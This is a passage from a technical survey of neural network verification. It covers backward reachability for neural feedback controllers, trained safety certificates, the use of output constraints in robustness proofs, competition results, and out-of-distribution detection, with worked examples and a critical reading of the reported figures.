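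Marzari and colleagues also prove a coverage guarantee, assuming the preimage is a union of sufficiently large boxes. The guarantee requires enough training examples to fill every cell of a fine grid. For the formation task, with eight inputs and the tree depth they used, that would be more than 10¹⁵ examples instead of 20,000. The coverage figures in the table are therefore estimated from 10,000 test points, as PREMAP's are.

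Even when everything works as intended, the guarantee allows an accepted box to contain some bad inputs. A box in which one input in a million fails will pass a test of 688 inputs more than 99.9% of the time. The bad inputs could also be concentrated in one region. In eight dimensions, every input could fail within a smaller box with sides half as long, because that box fills only 1/256 of the volume, or 0.39%, and R = 0.995 permits 0.5%. Random inputs would rarely land there, but a controller whose own movements steer it towards that region could reach it every time.

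This matters less where a later check will catch mistakes. For example, *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar enumeration to guide the training of a network. Marzari and colleagues suggest combining RF-ProVe with other verification methods. One way would be to pass its boxes to a forward verifier, which could treat each as an ordinary robustness problem and prove it, find a bad input or split it further. Only the boxes the verifier proved would count towards the share.

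## Finding the states from which a controller reaches danger

To prove that a controller is safe, one has to follow the machine it controls from one state to the next. A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, such as its position and speed. In a neural feedback loop, a network π reads the state x(t) at each time step and chooses an action. The machine then moves to the state

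x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bπ(x(t)).

The matrix A describes how the machine would move without any action, and B describes the effect of the action.

The right-hand side is a function of the current state, so it has preimages. If the output set is unsafe, such as the positions an obstacle occupies, its preimage is the set of states to avoid one step earlier. The preimage of that preimage contains the states two steps from danger, and so on. Backward reachability analysis computes these sets.

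For example, suppose a robot moves along a line according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + π(x(t)), with π(x) = 1 − ½ReLU(x − 2).

A robot advances one metre per step until it passes x = 2, after which it slows down and moves from x to 2 + x/2. An obstacle occupies the positions from 3 to 3.5. The robot is in the obstacle after one step exactly when it starts in [2, 3], after two steps exactly when it starts in [1, 2], and after three steps exactly when it starts in [0, 1]. For example, a robot that starts at 0.5 moves to 1.5, 2.5 and then 3.25, which is inside the obstacle.

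### What the complement guarantees

An over-approximation is safe because it leaves out no dangerous state. If a verifier returned [1.8, 3.1] as the one-step set, an engineer would needlessly avoid the harmless position 1.9. If it returned [2.2, 3], the engineer might start the robot at 2.1, and one step later the robot would be at 3.05, inside the obstacle.

Starting outside the one-step over-approximation guarantees safety only for the next step. To guarantee safety for T steps, the starting state has to lie outside the unsafe set and each of the over-approximations for 1 to T steps. In the example, a robot that starts at −0.5 is safe for three steps but hits the obstacle on the fourth.

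Sometimes the one-step set is enough to guarantee safety permanently. Rober and colleagues prove that if this set lies entirely inside the unsafe set, a machine that starts outside the unsafe set can never enter it. To enter, the machine would have to be in the one-step set just before, so it would already be in the unsafe set.

These guarantees apply only at the time steps, not between them. If the robot never slowed down, it would go from 2.7 to 3.7 in one step. The analysis would count 2.7 as safe, even though the robot had driven through the obstacle. The engineer can prevent this by using shorter steps or enlarging the obstacle in the analysis.

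Working forward from the starting states can also prove safety, but it has trouble when the machine's possible routes divide. Rober and colleagues trained a ground robot to steer around an obstacle. Some starting positions led it above the obstacle and others below. A single convex set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the forward method failed after 0.5 seconds. The backward method took 2 seconds and proved that none of the starting positions led to the obstacle. Splitting the starting positions could have made the forward method work, but only if the cut exactly followed the line where the network switches from one route to the other.

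### Going back several steps

The simplest way to go back t steps is to over-approximate the set of states that reach the unsafe set in one step, treat the result as the new unsafe set, and repeat. This method is sound, but each round also encloses the excess from earlier rounds.

This can happen even without a neural network. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45° about the origin, and the unsafe set is a square centred there with its sides parallel to the axes. The one-step preimage is the same square turned by 45°, and the tightest axis-aligned box around it has twice the area. If the verifier uses each box as the target for the next step, the area doubles every time, and after ten steps the box is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too large. Ten rotations of 45° turn the square onto itself, so a verifier that handled all ten steps together and drew one box at the end would get the exact answer.

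In INVPROP, Kotha and colleagues handle the steps together by stacking t copies of the loop into one deep network. They keep the original unsafe set as its output set, so they never replace the target with an approximation. The relaxed ReLUs still introduce error, which the repeated passes reduce.

The stack has to carry the term Ax(t) through the controller's ReLU layers unchanged. Subtracting a lower limit M from each coordinate keeps it from being negative, so the ReLU does not alter it, and M is added back afterwards. These extra neurons are always on, so they need no triangles. The last linear layer of each copy merges with the first layer of the next, so ten copies of a three-layer loop have 21 layers instead of 30.

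### ReBReach-LP and DRIP

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes an earlier backward method, but it finds states that are certain to reach the target. That suits goals better than obstacles. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) turned to over-approximations, with two algorithms called BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP. One step back takes three calculations:

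1. Ignore the network and find a box that contains every state from which some permitted action leads to the target.
2. Use CROWN to find linear functions that bound the network's action over that box.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among the states in the box from which some action between those linear functions leads to the target. This takes two linear programs per coordinate.

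Suppose the robot on the line may take any action between −2 and 2. The first calculation gives the box [1, 5.5]. The neuron's pre-activation, x − 2, ranges from −1 to 3.5 over this box, so the neuron is unstable, and the third calculation gives [2, 3.45] instead of [2, 3].

BReach-LP works backward one step at a time. ReBReach-LP adds a second round of linear programs that include the constraints from all the later steps. In a five-step test by Rober and colleagues, the final box's excess area was 24.5 times the area of the tightest possible box with BReach-LP and 2.97 times with ReBReach-LP, which took 3.4 seconds instead of 1.5.

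ReBReach-LP tightens the limits on the state at each step. However, its bounds on the hidden neurons start from the first box, which depends on what the machine could do, regardless of its controller.

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) addressed this by relaxing the network again after each round, with the smaller region of states as the new domain. In the robot example, the neuron is always on over [2, 3.45], so the second round returns the exact set, [2, 3].

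DRIP also replaces the boxes with polytopes. For each face of the target, it computes a linear function of the current state that bounds the next state's position relative to that face. Each function gives a half-space without requiring a linear program or a manually chosen direction.

The full version of DRIP then bounds the network over the polytope itself by writing each state as a weighted average of the polytope's corners. This preserves the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 from the earlier example, which a box loses because the box around the remaining triangle is the whole square. The sum is at most 0 at all three corners of the triangle, so the neuron is off throughout it. A faster variant puts a box around the polytope first and loses the constraint.

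On a problem with two inputs, DRIP's error was 371 times lower than BReach-LP's, with a similar run time of about 0.3 seconds. For a ground robot, after 15 rounds of refinement, the computed set of states that could reach the obstacle in one step lay entirely inside the obstacle. This proved that a robot starting outside the obstacle could never hit it.

DRIP still reuses its previous approximation as the next target, and Everett and colleagues calculate that the number of faces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. DRIP also tightens the hidden neurons' bounds only through the region of states.

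### Ten steps and six dimensions

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP on two control problems. The first is the double integrator, a standard model of an object whose controller sets its acceleration. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and an action u changes them to p + v + u/2 and v + u. The unsafe set covers positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. The task is to enclose the states that reach this set after ten steps.

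The second problem involves a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, described by three position coordinates and three velocities. The task is to prove that it will not hit an obstacle from a given set of starting states. The volumes in the table refer to a box in the three position coordinates.

| Problem | Method | Splitting | Size of the over-approximation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBReach-LP | yes | ratio 4,021 | 42.9 |
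| Double integrator | INVPROP | none | ratio 1.46 | 17.9 |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP | none | volume 64 | 11.8 |
| Quadrotor | ReBReach-LP | 15,625 parts | volume 0.064 | 662.2 |
| Quadrotor | INVPROP | none | volume 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

A ratio of 4,021 after ten steps would result if the over-approximation's excess grew by a factor of about 2.3 at each step. INVPROP's enclosure was about 2,750 times smaller than ReBReach-LP's. Some of that gain must come from the enclosure's shape, because INVPROP used 40 half-spaces and ReBReach-LP used boxes, which fit slanted sets badly. The comparison does not show how much. It also leaves out DRIP, whose implementation was numerically unstable over ten steps. Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP did better than DRIP in preliminary experiments, but give no figures.

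For the quadrotor, the paper's text reports that INVPROP's set is 257 times smaller and that INVPROP was 3.29 times faster, but the figures in its table imply factors of about 2,570 and 3.1. A misplaced decimal point could explain the first discrepancy. INVPROP's set is far smaller either way. A cube with the volume given in the table would have sides about 0.03 units long, compared with 2 units for the obstacle.

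The speed comparison is less impressive. The 15,625 parts come from dividing each of the six coordinates into five, which Rober and colleagues found was the coarsest uniform grid that could prove this scenario safe. Their guided method, which divides only where the approximation is poor, reduced their run time from 1,365 seconds to 28. INVPROP took 214 seconds on different hardware. Someone who only needs the safety proof might prefer the guided method. INVPROP's much smaller set would help if the drone had to start closer to the obstacle.

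### What these tests leave out

Both problems have small networks and linear dynamics. The equations are also assumed to be exact, with no wind, sensor noise or delay. A gust could push a real drone from a state just outside the computed set into the obstacle.

The unsafe sets also leave out some collisions, because they restrict velocity as well as position. In the double integrator, an object that reaches position 4.7 with a velocity of 1 is outside the unsafe set, which only includes velocities up to 0.25. The quadrotor's unsafe set only includes velocities between −1 and 1 in each direction. To rule out every collision, the set would have to include every velocity the machine can reach.

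Nonlinear dynamics need a further approximation. Rober and colleagues enclose each nonlinear function between piecewise linear ones and solve mixed-integer programs. They tried this on a ground robot whose network outputs a speed and a heading. The backward sets unexpectedly extended outward from the far side of the obstacle.

The cause was that they represented the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. Both ends of that range point right. The training data used angles near 0 just above the horizontal axis and near 2π just below it. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere between those positions it has to output π, which points left and sends the robot back into the obstacle. The starting positions in the test were on the other side of the obstacle, so the proof of safety still held. With angles from −π to π, the same flaw would have appeared on the starting side.

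### Nonlinear machines and disturbances

More recent work adds disturbances. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, study loops of the form

x(t+1) = x(t) + δ(F(x(t)) + π(x(t)) + ε),

where F can be nonlinear, δ is the length of a time step and ε is any disturbance within known limits. A state can now have many possible successors. For obstacles, the relevant set contains every state from which some disturbance leads to the target. For goals, it contains only the states from which every disturbance does.

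In the robot example, suppose a disturbance can shift each new position by up to 0.1. States from 1.9 to 3.2 might then reach the obstacle in one step, and those from 2.2 to 2.8 are certain to reach it. An over-approximation of the first set proves that the robot avoids the obstacle from any state outside the approximation. If the same positions were a goal, proving that the robot arrives would take an under-approximation of the second set. A disturbance can also represent model error, but only if the engineer can prove a limit on that error.

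Akinwande and colleagues extend DRIP's refinement loop to these systems in an algorithm called DRiPy. It encloses the nonlinear functions, encodes the controller with mixed-integer constraints, bounds each coordinate, then repeats the process on the smaller box. They compared it with HyBReach-MILP, the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues, over five steps. The table gives results for the smallest controller they trained for each system.

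| System | State variables | Volume: HyBReach-MILP | Volume: DRiPy | Seconds: HyBReach-MILP | Seconds: DRiPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle car | 4 | 1,840 | 40 | 5,501 | 1,898 |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 373,000 | 125 | 1,872 | 1,166 |

HyBReach-MILP often ran out of time on these problems, which partly explains its loose bounds. On an easier benchmark, a cart with an actuator, DRiPy's set was only 3.5 times smaller than HyBReach-MILP's and took longer to compute. The reported figures are volumes, not approximation ratios, so they do not measure how close either method came to the true set.

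The full strategy, FaBRIC, computes sets forward from the starting states and backward from the unsafe set. If the forward sets avoid the unsafe set and the last of them avoids all the backward sets, the machine is safe over the combined number of steps. For the unicycle car, 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps took 292 seconds, compared with 1,303 seconds for 50 forward steps. For the attitude problem, the time fell from 6,980 to 4,001 seconds. FaBRIC was slower on the cart, where going forward alone took 2 seconds.

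FaBRIC needs a separate backward run to prove that the machine reaches its goal, while one forward run can determine both whether it reaches the goal and whether it avoids danger. Proving both properties for the attitude problem therefore took up to twice as long with FaBRIC as with the forward method alone.

### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

A backward set can consist of several separate pieces, which a box or a single polytope cannot represent exactly. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes instead. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points given by a linear formula in which some variables range from −1 to 1 and others must be exactly −1 or 1. Linear equations can link the variables. For example, if b is −1 or 1 and c lies between −1 and 1, the formula

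x = b + 0.1c

describes the two intervals [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1]. With k two-valued variables, one formula can describe up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

A ReLU's graph is a hybrid zonotope, so Zhang and Xu can represent the whole control loop exactly. They compute the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state that follows some steps later. They then keep the pairs whose second state is unsafe and read off the starting states. The set of pairs does not depend on the unsafe set, so they could reuse the pairs for a different unsafe set.

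Exact preimages remain difficult under this approach, because checking whether the resulting set is empty still requires a mixed-integer program. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of binary variables. They rank the unstable neurons in all layers by the areas of their triangles, then treat those with large triangles exactly and relax the others. A higher limit gives a tighter set that is harder to work with.

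The method covers recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory from one step to the next. It uses one recurrent network as the controller and another as a model of the machine. The sets are exact for these two networks, but the second only approximates the real machine.

### Training a certificate for all future steps

The methods above usually work backward over a fixed number of steps, while a safety certificate is a single function that is meant to cover all future steps. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, this function, V(x), measures the worst violation of a safety rule on the path that starts at x. If V(x) ≤ 0, the machine never breaks the rule from x. Computing V on a grid is impractical for machines with many state variables, so researchers train a network to approximate it and then have to prove that the approximation is safe.

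Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that x obeys the safety rule, and let f(x) be the next state under a fixed controller. The trained V is a valid certificate if, for every x with V(x) ≤ 0,

- h(x) ≤ 0, and
- V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition makes the current state safe, and the second keeps the next state in the certified region. By induction, the machine stays safe forever. The states that break either condition form a preimage,

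{ x : V(x) ≤ 0 and max(h(x), V(f(x))) > 0 },

and the certificate is valid exactly when this set is empty.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues use this preimage to train V. Decision trees, similar to those in RF-ProVe, find boxes that seem to contain violations. The program samples states from the boxes, keeps those that violate a condition and trains V to correct them. When it has found no violations for some time, it calls a mixed-integer verifier, which either certifies V or returns a violation for further training.

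The boxes need no guarantee because the proof comes entirely from the verifier. If a box contains harmless states, the program discards them, and if the boxes miss a violation, the verifier can still find it.

Clement and colleagues compared this with an existing method that finds violations by gradient search, using the same verifier. They measured the certified region as a share of the states from which a 100-step simulation stayed safe. The table gives averages over three runs.

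| Task | Certified share: gradient search | Certified share: enumeration | Total seconds: gradient search | Total seconds: enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Pole on a cart | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |
| Racing car | none in 150 minutes | 61.6% | – | 1,729 |

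Enumeration was faster on every task, but the evidence that it produces larger regions is weaker. According to the abstract, the regions grew on all the benchmarks, but the cart's region shrank slightly. Clement and colleagues attribute this to the region's curved boundary, which boxes fit poorly. The differences for the cart and the unicycle are smaller than the variation between runs. The gain for the robot arm is clear. When Clement and colleagues replaced the boxes with uniform random sampling on that task, training produced no certificate within 5,000 iterations, whereas enumeration needed about 2,130.

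They then used the racing car's certificate as a shield. At each step, the shield computes where the main controller's action would take the car. If V is at most 0 there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield switches to a simpler backup controller, for which they had verified the certificate.

In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the main controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times. With the shield, the car completed all five runs without a crash, and the shield intervened in about 58% of steps on average. Clement and colleagues also tested the certificate on a real one-tenth-scale car, which avoided six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

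Five runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of over 40%. The shielded car also braked when its predicted state left the certified region. The certificate does not cover this braking, so the test cannot show how much of the success came from the certificate.

The shield's guarantee assumes that a learned model of the car under the backup controller matches the real dynamics exactly throughout the certified region. The verified model also keeps the width of the free corridor constant, but the width changes on a track with obstacles.

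Clement and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for errors in the learned model. Suppose the model's prediction f̂(x) is never more than a distance e from the real next state, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + Le,

so it would be enough to prove that V(f̂(x)) ≤ −Le throughout the certified region. They have not yet verified a certificate with this margin, and doing so would require a proven limit on e for the real car.

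## Using output constraints to prove robustness

The safety certificates in the previous section were valid exactly when a certain preimage was empty, and robustness can also be stated in terms of empty preimages. A classifier is robust on a region if it gives every input there the right label. Let f(x) be the score of the right label minus the score of one other label. The right label scores higher than the other throughout the region if the preimage, the set of inputs there with f(x) ≤ 0, is empty.

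Kotha and colleagues therefore add f(x) ≤ 0 as an output constraint, so the verifier can ignore inputs that the network classifies correctly. In one sentence of their explanation, they mistakenly write the constraint as f(x) ≥ 0, though the formula just before it has the right sign. With the reversed constraint, the verifier would keep the correctly classified inputs and discard the violations it is meant to find.

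### Assuming that a violation exists

Adding this constraint sets up a proof by contradiction. The verifier assumes that a violation exists and computes bounds that any violation would have to satisfy. If those bounds contradict each other, no violation exists. If the network does have a violation, that input satisfies every valid bound, so the bounds can't contradict each other and the verifier can't prove a false claim.

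Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. Two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes two scores:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5)

The claim is that y₂ is always greater than y₁. The second neuron is always on. The first neuron's pre-activation, z = x₁ − x₂, ranges from −2 to 2, so its triangle gives y₁ ≤ 0.5z + 1. Hence

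y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

The right side falls to −0.5 when both inputs are −1. The true minimum of y₂ − y₁ is 0.5, so the claim is true, but this bound can't prove it.

Now suppose that some input violates the claim, so y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Then 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 must also be at most 0, which confines the violation to a small triangle in one corner of the square. In that triangle, z lies between −1/3 and 1. The narrower bounds give y₁ ≤ 0.75z + 0.25, and therefore

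y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25 ≥ 0.25.

Any violation would have to satisfy both y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25, so there are none.

Yang and colleagues find the new bounds on z with a linear programming solver. INVPROP can get the same bounds using its multipliers. For the upper limit, it bounds −z + γ(y₂ − y₁) from below. At γ = 2 this gives 4x₂ + 3, which is at least −1, so z ≤ 1. For the lower limit, it bounds z + γ(y₂ − y₁) from below. At γ = 2/3 this gives (4/3)x₁ + 1, which is at least −1/3, so z ≥ −1/3.

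The whole improvement comes from the hidden neuron. Adding γ(y₂ − y₁) to the output's own bound of −0.5 would only multiply that bound by 1 + γ, so it would stay negative.

### DeepSRGR

Yang and colleagues built this method into a program called DeepSRGR. It starts with DeepPoly, a form of backward bound propagation similar to CROWN. If DeepPoly can't rule out an incorrect label, DeepSRGR assumes that this label scores higher than the correct one and uses linear programs to find new limits for every input and every unstable neuron. It then runs DeepPoly again with those limits, and repeats the process up to five times for each incorrect label.

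Once DeepSRGR has proved that a wrong label can't outscore the right one, it can add that result as a constraint when it tests the next wrong label. It can also test for a tie between the two labels instead of a higher score for the wrong one. Suppose the network classifies the original image correctly but misclassifies an altered one. The scores change continuously along the straight line between the two images, so at some point the right label must tie with a wrong one for the highest score. If the region contains no such tie, it contains no misclassified image. The constraint y₂ = y₁ is stronger than y₂ ≤ y₁, so it can tighten the bounds further.

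On 21 pairs of a network and a handwritten digit, the largest pixel change that DeepSRGR could verify was about 10% to 38% larger than DeepPoly's. Running more rounds helped little. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20 on 15 images that DeepSRGR had failed to verify, it verified two of them. Raising the limit to 50 verified no others. The passes stalled similarly on the example that needed branch and bound.

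When a proof fails, the last input box still contains every possible violation for that rival. Adding up the volumes of these boxes gives a proven upper limit on the share of inputs that the network misclassifies. In tests on aircraft-avoidance networks, this limit was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of cases.

### Several rivals at once

A digit classifier has nine rival labels, and an image is a violation if any of them scores higher than the correct label. This condition is a disjunction, meaning at least one of its parts must hold, but a linear program needs a conjunction, where all of them hold. DeepSRGR therefore tests each rival separately, which can require nine sets of intermediate bounds for one image.

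*ARENA* (Zhong, Ta and Khoo) tests several rival labels together by taking the convex hull of their output sets. This saves computation but weakens the constraint. In the paper's example, the right label's score is y₁ and the rivals' scores are y₂ and y₃, which lie between 0 and 2. The hull contains the point where y₁ = 2 and both rivals score 1, because that point is halfway between a tie with one rival and a tie with the other, even though the right label has the highest score there.

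In the example, DeepPoly's lower bound on y₁ − y₂ was −0.2. Assuming that only y₂ might win raised it to 0.7, while assuming that either rival might win raised it to 0.2. Both new bounds are enough to rule out y₂, and the run that covers both rivals also rules out y₃, but its weaker bound might not be enough on a harder problem.

ARENA makes up for some of this loss with constraints that relate three ReLUs at a time. It also runs the network on the linear programs' solutions to check whether any is a real violation. It settled 15.8% more images than DeepSRGR on average, in comparable time. Zhong and colleagues gave conflicting comparisons with α,β-CROWN. They wrote in the abstract for a January 2023 conference talk that ARENA verified more images, but in their technical report they wrote that it settled 79.3% as many on selected networks.

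A disjunction can even make the output constraint useless, because each added "or", unlike an added "and", can only enlarge the set of possible violations and never shrink it. Suppose a hidden neuron's pre-activation z lies between −2 and 2. If every violation must have z ≥ −1 and z ≤ 1, the verifier can halve the neuron's range. If every violation must have z ≤ −1 or z ≥ 1, violations could lie at both ends of the range, so a single interval covering them can't shrink at all.

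### The test on digit classifiers

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four of Yang and colleagues' networks, with 50 images each. They set the permitted pixel changes to make verification difficult, from 0.015 for the deepest network to 0.037 for the shallowest. α,β-CROWN had five minutes per image both with and without INVPROP, and INVPROP tightened the bounds of every layer except the input. The DeepSRGR figures come from Yang and colleagues, who set no time limit.

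| Hidden layers × neurons | Verified: DeepSRGR | Verified: α,β-CROWN | Verified: with INVPROP | Average seconds: DeepSRGR | Average seconds: α,β-CROWN | Average seconds: with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 781 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 × 100 | 31 | 38 | 39 | 1,689 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 6 × 200 | 25 | 29 | 30 | 6,178 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 9 × 200 | 36 | 37 | 40 | 8,960 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

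For the 6 × 200 network, Kotha and colleagues list 31 for DeepSRGR, but Yang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives 25. The 31 would put DeepSRGR, the older program, ahead of both versions of α,β-CROWN. It is probably a copying error, since the row above has the same figure.

INVPROP raised the number of images proved robust from 149 to 154 out of 200. Some of the remaining images may have real violations, and no sound verifier could prove those robust, so the gain may be more than 2.5% of the provable images. It is still only five images, three of them on one network.

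INVPROP was slower on average on the 6 × 100 network, possibly only because it verified one more image. The averages are far too low to include images that ran for the full five minutes, so they probably cover only verified images. In that case, the 38 images verified without INVPROP took about 255 seconds in total, and the 39 verified with it took about 339. One extra image that took about 85 seconds would explain the difference. Kotha and colleagues also report that INVPROP was faster on all but a few individual images.

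The much larger gap between DeepSRGR and the other two is partly due to hardware. Yang and colleagues ran their linear programs on CPUs, while Kotha and colleagues used a GPU. DeepSRGR also lacks α,β-CROWN's branch and bound, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of replacing the linear programs.

### The test on object detection

The larger test used a simplified version of YOLO, the object-detection network mentioned earlier. This version has 167,000 neurons and takes images of 52 × 52 pixels with three colour channels, or 8,112 inputs. For each of 169 cells in the image, it outputs five boxes that might contain an object.

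In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that the property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. It is therefore violated only when every relevant box fails to do so, which gives the verifier a conjunction of output constraints. Kotha and colleagues chose the benchmark partly for this reason.

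They started with 464 problems and set aside 348 that α,β-CROWN could prove within four seconds without tightening any intermediate bounds. Of the other 116, α,β-CROWN proved 48 within five minutes and ran out of time on the rest. With INVPROP, it proved six more and solved almost all of the problems faster. These runs applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers.

The number of hard problems proved rose by an eighth, from 48 to 54, but 62 remained unsolved. Including the easy problems, the share proved rose from 85.3% to 86.6%. This is a useful improvement to an already strong verifier, but far smaller than the gain on the control problems, where INVPROP's enclosure was thousands of times tighter than the earlier method's.

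There are two likely reasons for the difference. A robustness problem starts from a small region around one image, so the ordinary intermediate bounds are already fairly tight. α,β-CROWN can also remove relaxation error by splitting neurons. In Yang and colleagues' two-input example, splitting on the sign of z proves the claim without any output constraint:

- If z ≥ 0, then y₂ − y₁ = 2x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5.
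- If z ≤ 0, then y₂ − y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is also at least 0.5.

The output constraint is therefore most useful where it saves many splits. Kotha and colleagues report run times and proofs but not the number of splits, so we can't tell from their results how often it did.

### What the leading verifiers use now

α,β-CROWN includes INVPROP as an option, but it is unclear whether the program's competition entries depend on it. In 2025, eight teams took part in the annual competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. The team's description of its 2026 entry lists bound propagation, branch and bound, cutting planes and mixed-integer programming, but not INVPROP. The teams in second and third place don't list output constraints among their techniques either.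 The competition scores each program as a whole, so the results can't show what any one technique contributed.

Two other entries do work with preimages. CORA, which came sixth, repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs to shrink the region it still has to check. NNV, which came fifth, can construct the complete set of violating inputs when its exact analysis is feasible.

The competition's file format already states every problem as an inverse question. Each specification describes a violation, and a program proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the description. The 2026 results for the main track, which had 3,373 problems, include these entries:

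| Program | Place | Properties proved | Violations found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| CORA | 6 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a violation and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found most of the violations but proved only about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN. Not every team entered every benchmark, so the totals partly reflect which problems each program could read.

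When researchers first tested the ACAS Xu aircraft-avoidance networks, some proofs took days or never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 of those problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The benchmarks now also include power-grid models, small vision transformers, controllers with safety certificates and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A new version of the file format can express properties that involve several networks at once.

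Robustness proofs for image classifiers can still be slow, even when the networks were trained to make such proofs easier. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems from six such networks within 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 of these problems, deliberately including many of the slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

The organisers also changed which violations they accept. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting inputs that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that the exact preimage might be empty while the slightly enlarged one is not, so a correct proof and an accepted violation could contradict each other. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. If the network's output misses the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but the organisers don't use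 such a near miss to penalise another program's proof.

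## Checking which inputs a classifier accepts as familiar

A robustness proof starts from an image with a known label. In use, a classifier also receives inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to a digit classifier, and an ordinary classifier labels them anyway. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the usual way to detect such an input is to compute a score and reject the input if the score passes a threshold.

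A classifier's confidence is a natural measure of how familiar an input is, but it can be high even far from the training data. The classifier computes probabilities by exponentiating each class's score and dividing by the total, and its confidence is the largest probability. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) explains why this measure fails far from the data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so some of them extend to infinity, and the gaps between the class scores usually keep growing there. For example, if a two-class classifier's scores differ by 2x + 1, its confidence is 95% at x = 1 and within a billionth of 100% at x = 10, even if all the training data lie near 0.

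Kotha and colleagues study a classifier with an extra output for "unfamiliar". It has scores y₀ and y₁ for two ordinary classes and y₂ for everything else. To train it, they drew random points from the input domain, discarded those close to any training point and labelled the rest unfamiliar. The classifier accepts an input as familiar if

max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂.

The inputs a classifier accepts as familiar are the preimage of the set of outputs that count as acceptance. Training on artificial outliers doesn't guarantee that the classifier rejects the points between those outliers, but an over-approximation of the preimage can prove that it does.

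### Turning the maximum into a layer

The condition is not a linear inequality, so Kotha and colleagues add a layer to the network that computes the maximum:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

If a is larger, the ReLU returns a − b and the sum is a. Otherwise it returns 0 and leaves b.

The new layer also has to carry b past the ReLU. As in the control problems, the encoding shifts b by a proven lower bound M, so that b = ReLU(b − M) + M. The formula b = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) is also correct, but it loses precision when the verifier relaxes it. If b lies between −4 and 4, the triangle relaxation of each ReLU allows an output of up to 2 at b = 0, so the relaxed difference could be anything from −2 to 2. The score y₂ passes through the ReLU with the same kind of shift, and the output set becomes a single linear inequality.

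A small example shows what the resulting enclosure proves. Let the domain be [−4, 4], with training data near −2 for class 0 and near 2 for class 1, and suppose training has produced

y₀ = −x

y₁ = x

y₂ = 1 + 2ReLU(x − 2) + 2ReLU(−x − 2).

The larger familiar score is |x|, and the network accepts x exactly when |x| lies between 1 and 3. The encoding represents this maximum as ReLU(−2x) + x. Over the whole domain, the triangle's upper edge for the ReLU is 4 − x, so the relaxed maximum can be 4 at every x. Since y₂ ≥ 2x − 3, an accepted input must satisfy 2x − 3 ≤ 4, which gives x ≤ 3.5. By symmetry, x ≥ −3.5.

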